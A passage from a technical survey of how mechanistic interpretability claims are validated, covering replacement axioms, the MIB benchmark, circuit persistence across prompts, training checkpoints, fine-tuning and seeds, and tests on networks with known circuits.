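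The purpose of an explanation determines which failures matter. Leaving out L′ is harmless if the goal is only to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but it would mislead someone who planned to change those answers by editing L.

### Replacing blocks with readable functions

All these tests use activations that the network itself computed. A more demanding test replaces part of the network with a human-readable description of what that part computes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions, called axioms, for such a description to be valid.

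The network consists of several blocks, and the description has one step Hᵢ for each block. The network works with vectors and the description with symbols, so researchers need two translations. The function αᵢ turns the activations after block i into symbols, much as a probe does, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Let hᵢ be the network's activations after block i, sᵢ the description's symbols after step i, y the network's normal output, and Rᵢ the part of the network after block i. The axioms are:

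- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(hᵢ) = sᵢ. The description has the right symbols after running from the start.
- Component equivalence: αᵢ(hᵢ) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)). Each step is right when it starts from the network's own activations.
- Prefix replaceability: Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = y. The output stays the same when the description replaces all blocks up to i.
- Component replaceability: Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)))) = y. The output stays the same when the description replaces block i alone.

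Each equation may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The versions for whole prefixes are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the full description could be wrong on as many as 20%. Palumbo and colleagues criticise how people use causal abstraction in practice, because IIA does not directly compare the intermediate values. They regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

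Their main example is a small transformer with two blocks that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and up to five variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The model was right on 99.76% of test puzzles. Palumbo and colleagues described its method as a short program:

1. The first block reads the text as a list of clauses.
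2. The second block tries out assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons in the MLP respond to puzzles that particular assignments satisfy.
3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

The second step has two versions. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments, any of which should activate it. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper bounds on the failure rates at 95% confidence.

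| Part | Wrong symbols, % | Outputs changed by the replacement, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | Less than 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Trying assignments, with decision trees | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Trying assignments, with simple lists | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| Output layer alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The simple lists predicted the neurons less accurately but preserved the output better. A single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure in the first column, but it often doesn't change the answer, because the last step needs only one active neuron and many puzzles activate several. If Palumbo and colleagues had checked only the outputs, they would have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons.

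The results also depend on the translations. When the description replaced the neurons, γ gave every active neuron an activation of 2, although α counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 25% of outputs with the decision trees and 14% with the lists, so the strong results apply to the description combined with amplification. The near-perfect score for reading the clauses depends on treating "a or b" and "b or a" as the same clause. If the order counts, the failure rate is 85%.

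Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of a one-block transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. According to this explanation, the model represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer that maximises a sum of cosines. Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence like that required by the two component axioms, but had not tested whole prefixes. The explanation passed all four axioms with no observed errors, but this relied on treating intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place and compared them directly, the explanation's values never matched the model's.

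Both models are tiny and perform tasks that short programs can already do. For production models, researchers have so far used large learned substitutes more often than readable code.

### A common benchmark

Until recently, most researchers chose their own tasks for testing new methods, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with standard tasks, models and pairs of inputs. Its main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Four of its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. A fifth, which asks for the country, continent or language of a city, appears in only one of the benchmark's two tracks.

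The circuit track evaluates methods for finding important components and connections. It measures faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. One score averages f over circuits of many sizes. The other averages the distance between f and 1, so lower is better. The best methods estimated the effects of patching from gradients, which is much faster than patching each connection separately. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they reduced the average distance to 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

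Patching each connection individually did even better there (0.02) but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. In a further model with a known circuit, it ranked the true connections less accurately than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

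The variable track tests substitutability directly. Participants propose where a model stores a variable from a given algorithm, and the benchmark measures IIA. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. Patching the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A, B, C and D and its answer is D, while the source question has options P, Q, R and S and its answer is Q. Patching the position should produce B, the second option in the base question, while patching the letter should produce Q.

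The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each entry is the IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the experimenter patched | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
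| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS generally did best. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons (here, the individual entries of any activation vector) and usually did worse, even though they are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together. The comparison favours DAS because it uses the algorithm's answers to construct its directions, while training could only select from existing neurons or autoencoder features. But this restriction applied to both neurons and autoencoder features, so it does not explain why the features did no better than neurons. The result concerns variables that researchers had already thought of, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding unexpected ones.

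No method convincingly found a variable for the carried 1. Scores were low for Llama and no better than chance for Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a way that directions can't capture.

The benchmark also covered the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which carry information about both the position and the identity of the repeated name. DAS separated the two signals better than any assignment of whole heads. The mean squared error in the predicted logit difference fell from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. These improvements are modest, and the remaining errors are large.

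*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that a research workshop ran later in 2025 using the benchmark. In the circuit track, averaging the results of several methods raised the mean faithfulness on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task to 2.43, from 1.85 for the strongest gradient-based method in the original benchmark. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, so these circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the model does. They isolate the helpful components well but do not match the model's behaviour more closely. Another team discarded connections that helped on some examples and hurt on others, which reduced the distance from the full model to 0.01–0.04 on the indirect-object task. On Llama's multiple-choice questions, however, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

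Only one team entered the variable track. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from the team's two methods, which used low-dimensional and nonlinear maps from activations to variables. Nonlinear maps can find variables that no rotation would reveal, but they also make a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) easier to achieve. An unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

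## Tests of persistence across inputs, training runs and models

Most of the tests so far examine one finished network on prompts from a handful of templates. But a mechanism is by definition repeatable, so claiming to have found one implies that it also operates on untested prompts. If researchers select a circuit because it works on 500 prompts, its score on those prompts partly reflects that selection. Testing the circuit on new prompts from the same templates removes this bias, but doesn't show whether the circuit depends on the templates or on when training stopped.

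Many things can vary between one test and the next, and a failure has a different meaning for each of them.

| What changes | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Wording or content of the input | The circuit belongs to a template, or the model handles the variants differently |
| Position within a long answer | The component starts the behaviour, but something else keeps it going |
| Training checkpoint | Training has moved the work to other parts or replaced the method |
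| Fine-tuning | Findings about a base model do not carry over to products built from it |
| Random seed | The result reflects accidents of one training run |
| Model size or family | The result depends on scale, architecture or training data |

Researchers have studied the second row least. The circuit studies below score only a single next word, but an assistant's answer may contain hundreds, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", those words may be enough to keep it refusing, even if the component that started the refusal no longer has an effect. An experimenter could test this by ablating the component only at the first word of the answer, and then only at later words.

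Discovery methods also give different results from run to run on the same network. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a discovery method with five random seeds on each of two protein language models. In the first model, 180 attention heads appeared in at least one of the five circuits, and 149 of those appeared in at least four. In the second, the figures were 124 and 102. Neurons recurred less consistently, with 3,394 of 9,461 appearing in at least four circuits in the first model and 3,510 of 19,233 in the second. A study that compares neurons across checkpoints therefore has to account for how much the results differ between runs on the same checkpoint. Some methods are more consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its own method 40 times on each of 100 image classes, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.97.

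### New wordings and new inputs

The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

Circuits for the same task can differ greatly depending on how the prompt is worded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The circuits fell into clearly separate groups by sentence template. One circuit promoted plural verbs in one sentence, but patching it in another sentence promoted singular verbs. Because the number of templates is unlimited, the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

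Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. Three runs per condition in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. This is evidence against the models having specialised by frequency, even though the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger.

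To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. The procedure detected the difference in six of these networks, where direct ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. On the copying task, the procedure could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points.

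Other circuits fail to transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs, including pairs of indirect-object prompts in all three models, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other's variant. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share 62 connections at the lower value and 70 at the higher. Because this difference is small, overlap is a poor substitute for running one circuit on the other's prompts.

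Overlap between circuits is hard to interpret without reference points. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. After a rewording of the instructions, one circuit in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped 75% with the original. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, and random ones by less than 5%, so rewording had changed the circuit no more than resampling the data would have. Renaming the labels in the prompt lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points, in the worst case to about the level seen between circuits for two different tasks.

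### Parts that recur in every task

The size of the parts also affects how persistent a circuit appears. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its prompts, then measured what share of each prompt's circuit those parts made up. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

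Attention heads and MLPs recurred across prompts partly because they also recurred in the circuits for other tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second discovery method, the difference was 5.4 points. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the parts that the first method chose were MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, though few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

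An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), found that the indirect-object circuit shares most of its components with the circuit for a seemingly unrelated task, naming the colour of one of several objects described in the prompt. If the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, such as picking one item from a list and copying it, then they are a mechanism for selecting and copying, and "the indirect-object mechanism" is too narrow a name for them. Li and Subramani's result is less encouraging because the parts their circuits share are mostly whole MLPs, to which nobody has assigned a specific job.

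### Training checkpoints

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how circuits develop as language models train. It followed four simple tasks in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, across 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences (from "Thursday" to "Friday", for instance) lost that function late in training, just as another head acquired it, and performance hardly changed.

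Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed, using three steps of the indirect-object procedure: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and writing the answer. For each step, they ablated the heads with the proposed role and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have played that role. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady through training even as heads took over roles from one another, whereas a new algorithm without these roles would have made them fall.

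This is good evidence, but it covers one task, with 70 example sentences, in one family of models. The procedure also searched for suitable heads again at every checkpoint, so the evidence supports the claim that some heads were filling these roles, which is weaker than the claim that a circuit found at one checkpoint would work at the next.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also examined individual neurons and repeated training runs. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410M. The models learned the task within the first 2% of training. At that point, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, such as those beginning "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", compared with 94.8% at the end of training.

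At each training checkpoint, one study ranked the neurons active at the subject and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Mean ablation of the group had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying the group's activations from the partner sentence had to move the preference at least halfway to the partner's. In Pythia-1B, this took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The groups were largely nested. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the step 8,000 group, 20 were in the step 50,000 group, and 18 remained at the end of training (step 143,000). Most runs of the smaller model were similar, although in two of them the number of neurons needed rose substantially during training.

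The attention heads were less stable than the neurons. Early in Pythia-1B's training, two heads carried the subject's number to the verb, but later a different head did so. Many of the same neurons stayed relevant and sent their signal through the new head. By the end of training, 18 neurons and this head carried most of the agreement signal.

The steps stay the same (register the subject's number, carry it to the verb, choose the form) while the parts that carry them out change. The shared running vector makes this easy, because a later component responds to the total, regardless of which heads contributed to it. If one head gradually does more of a job and another does less, the output stays the same, so training does not counteract the shift. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may also help keep performance steady during these shifts, but they did not test this.

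### Fine-tuning

Companies rarely release a base model without further training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit from a base model survives such training. In their task, the model reads sentences that place objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and then names the object in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, mean-ablating all other heads and leaving the MLPs running.

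| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added weight matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. The heads also seemed to have kept their roles of finding the position of the right box in the text and passing it on. When Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B, its performance improved, so the models' internal signals were still compatible.

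A search from scratch in the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72, so fine-tuning had kept most of the original circuit and added heads to it. None of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the models keep track of objects, so the study is weak evidence about fine-tuning that aims to remove or replace a behaviour.

### Random seeds and model sizes

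Two networks with the same design and data still start from different random weights. There is little reason to expect head 5.3 to have the same role in both, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with all their weights, would not change the function the network computes.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They may have the same function, appear at the same time in training, sit at a similar depth, have the same relations to other components, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, examining when they appeared in training and at what depth, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each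 head's score was its average attention to the previous token in ten English stories.

Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in models of every size. A single curve based only on the number of steps accounted for 95% of the variation in the best head's score across all the models. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher peak scores. Their depth was less predictable, and in the smallest model the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott did not intervene on any of the heads, so these are regularities in attention patterns, and nobody has yet shown that the heads perform the same function in each model.

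Tigges and colleagues found the indirect-object procedure in every Pythia model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. However, the circuit in Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads. The heads that lower the scores of names already mentioned also had different effects across model families. They hurt performance in GPT-2 small but improve it in the Pythia models, because there they mostly lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

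### Features from repeated autoencoder training

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, except that the network stays fixed and only the tool is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if some feature there pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

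About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the share of these unstable features, which had levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. A different type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features affected the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

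Together, the unstable features still spanned much the same region of activation space in each autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

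The recurrence of a region is limited evidence when the region is large. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features took up about 60% of the available dimensions, which leaves a lot undetermined. A researcher who finds an unstable feature with a convincing label can say that the model's activations vary in that region, but has little reason to treat that one direction as part of the network. Retraining is also a useful check on the tool used to find features. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic labels could still score well.

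### One task, two algorithms

In the cases above, the parts changed but the algorithm mostly stayed the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithm itself can differ between networks. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Both of the main algorithms they found place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

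The first, which they call the Clock, adds the two angles. This is the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had described. The second, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out which slice it falls in. The algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 both equal 8. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.87 for 3 + 5, but for 1 + 7 it gives every candidate 0, because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre. Pizza networks compensate for this by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

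Both kinds of network were right on every test input, so telling them apart required examining their internals. In a network with fixed, uniform attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. As the researchers moved gradually from uniform to ordinary attention, training switched quite sharply from producing Pizzas to producing Clocks, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles.

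McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar, but only approximately. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together when one counts around the circle in steps of a certain size. The right answer belongs to all the relevant sets, and the network rules out wrong answers by combining more step sizes. According to this theory, the number of step sizes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number one divides by, and the counts in trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve closely.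 *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this view by showing that the flat discs in Pizza networks are a projection of a torus, a surface that records both input angles.

### What has to stay the same

McCracken and colleagues don't deny that Clocks and Pizzas differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured, but they compare the two to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The two groups disagree about the level of description at which two mechanisms count as the same, and this question affects every result in this section.

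One criterion is that a mechanism must stay in the same components. This is the natural standard for anyone who wants to edit or monitor a network, because edits and monitors must target particular components. A monitor attached to Pythia-1B's two agreement heads early in training would have been on the wrong heads by the end. For this reason, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats circuit changes between templates as a threat to steering models through their circuits.

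The other answer is that only the mechanism's organisation has to recur. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers who find unstable components to look for a more abstract description that is stable, and to revise their account of the mechanism. Trott holds that only correspondence of function is strictly necessary and that the other four kinds add confidence.

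The second standard is more reasonable across training runs, where requiring the same head number would be absurd, but a vague enough description always persists. All the networks of Zhong and colleagues "compute the remainder", which is true but does not explain how they do it. Averaging can also produce stability by itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two samples of examples and averaged the feature directions in each. The connections had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on its two tasks, while the average directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 or more. The paper attributes this to the average being insensitive to which connections go into it.

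An abstract description has to rule out some possible results. The theory of McCracken and colleagues meets this requirement because it predicts how many step sizes a network will learn. But it doesn't predict that a network reduced to one circle will fail on pairs of numbers opposite each other on that circle if it uses the Pizza algorithm, and succeed on them if it uses the Clock algorithm. Predicting how a network will respond to damage requires the more detailed description, in which Pizza and Clock are different mechanisms.

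### Stating the range of a claim

A claim of persistence is incomplete until it says what persists and over what range. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, offer a model for this in their work on causal systems in general. They define an abstraction relative to two declared sets, the environments and the interventions over which it has to hold. This is more than success in one environment and less than success in all possible environments, which nobody could test. Applied to a network, the requirement would be

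max over conditions e in E of [average over interventions i in I of D(e, i)] ≤ ε

where E might contain templates, checkpoints or seeds, D is the gap between what the network did and what the explanation predicted, and ε is the largest gap the researcher will accept. Taking the maximum over conditions prevents easy templates from hiding a failure on a hard one. Joshi and colleagues would add that a study should name the exact quantity it estimates and the set of explanations its evidence cannot tell apart.

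In practice, a study could state:

- what must recur: the same components, the same roles and connections, or only the same algorithm;
- the conditions tested, including those where the claim failed;
- the intervention and the measure, which should be the same in every condition;
- whether the researchers carried the circuit over unchanged or searched for it again;
- the worst result, next to the results for random circuits and for repeated discovery in the same condition.

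A statement of scope for Prakash and colleagues' study might read: "In Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it, the same 72 heads keep at least 88% of the full model's accuracy on questions about seven boxes whose contents never move, when mean ablation removes all other heads and every MLP stays intact. Random circuits of the same size score about zero." This claim does not extend to stories in which the objects move, to answers longer than one word, or to Llama models trained from another seed.

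## Checking the tests on networks whose workings are known

A claim about a circuit can be wrong even when its range is carefully stated, because the test behind it may accept wrong explanations. Suppose researchers propose 100 circuits, 20 of which are right, and a test accepts 18 of the right ones and 42 of the wrong ones. The test missed only 10% of the right circuits, but it accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and 70% of the 60 circuits it accepted are wrong. On an ordinary network, researchers would know only that the test accepted 60 circuits. To measure its error rates, they need networks whose correct circuits they already know.

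Researchers can get a network whose workings are known by writing its weights themselves or by training it to follow a circuit chosen in advance. They can also use a network small enough for a computer to check every explanation of it, or add a mechanism of their own to a real language model.

### Compiled and trained networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what transformer blocks can do. An instruction that changes each item of a sequence separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects some positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the running vector, at right angles to every other variable's.

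One of the programs, the one Miller and colleagues used, computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 to mark each "x", and an attention head averages these marks over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Of the running vector's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares. An interpretability method that attributes the averaging to some other component is wrong.

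Even when a network's workings are known, the correct circuit has to be defined using the same kind of ablation as the method being tested.

Compiled networks are also unusually easy to interpret, because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the running vector into fewer dimensions. The "x" network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently replaced a separate dimension for each target position with a single number, so the program no longer described exactly what the network did. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating compiled networks as a minimum test. If a method fails on one,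 that is a bad sign, but passing is only weak evidence that the method works on ordinary networks.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to follow known circuits instead. They started from interchange intervention training, which leaves components outside the circuit free to interfere. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 using only component a, but training produces

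output = 3a + 2 + b − c, where a, b and c all equal x

Ordinary runs give the right answer because b and c cancel. Patching a also gives the right answer. But patching b alone changes the output, even though b is supposed to have no effect.

Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty for any change in the output when they patched a component outside the circuit. Without this penalty, some outside components had large effects. The researchers trained their main networks until patches inside and outside the circuit gave the right result on every validation example. The full collection has 86 transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The transformers' weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do.

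Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found a much less clear difference between the two. A fast method that estimates the effects of patches from gradients did poorly, but a refinement that combines gradients from several points between the two inputs was competitive with ACDC.

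These networks are trained so that patching a circuit component changes the answer as the circuit predicts. This rules out backup components like those in GPT-2 small, which can keep the answer the same when another component is patched. A method's accuracy on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles self-repair.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, wanted to know how many different explanations of a network would get a perfect score on the field's usual tests. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

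They searched in two ways, one of which was to find circuits first and interpret them afterwards. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits. An assignment counted as valid if the neuron's activations always matched the gate's output, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

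The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a place where the network might carry it out. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched all groups of neurons for matches to the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, after discarding any that were contained in another. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so a researcher who tested only one would have found complete support for it.

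One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. Both interpretations fit every input. They conflict less than they seem to, because the neuron holds the count and each interpretation keeps only part of it. Similarly, some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. The total therefore exaggerates the number of substantially different accounts, but this overlap can't explain why two different algorithms both got perfect scores.

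Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and found that larger networks had more explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations among networks with at least one rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts of explanations are undercounts, because the circuit search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

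Training networks to compute more gates at once reduced the ambiguity. The counts fell up to four gates and then stopped changing significantly. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. Language models use their weights to compute far more than one gate, so their ambiguity may be less extreme, though nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

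Méloux and colleagues extended the search to a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They counted circuits only in its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 that worked perfectly on the activations from the earlier layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

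The study is evidence against relying on a perfect score from one test. It does not measure how often the whole set of available tests would accept a wrong explanation, because the circuits only had to match the network's answers, and the researchers did not apply the stricter checks for completeness and minimality. It also does not settle whether a network's behaviour must have a single correct explanation. Choosing the simplest candidate, as measured by sparsity, did not single out one explanation either.

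### Patches that work through a disconnected copy

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer without touching the activation that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

c = x, d = x, e = 0, output = c + 2e

Unit d is a copy that feeds nothing, like the useless unit that a probe could read perfectly. Unit e could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Let the source input be 1 and the base input −1, so the activations (c, d, e) are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The experimenter patches along φ = (0, 1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of d and e. The source's reading along φ is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times φ, which is (0, 1, 1):

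(−1, −1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 0, 1)

The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the source's answer, although c is still −1. Patching d alone does nothing because it isn't connected to the output, and patching e alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the mixture changes the output because d differs between the inputs and e is connected to the output. The same happens for any pair of inputs, so this direction would get a perfect IIA.

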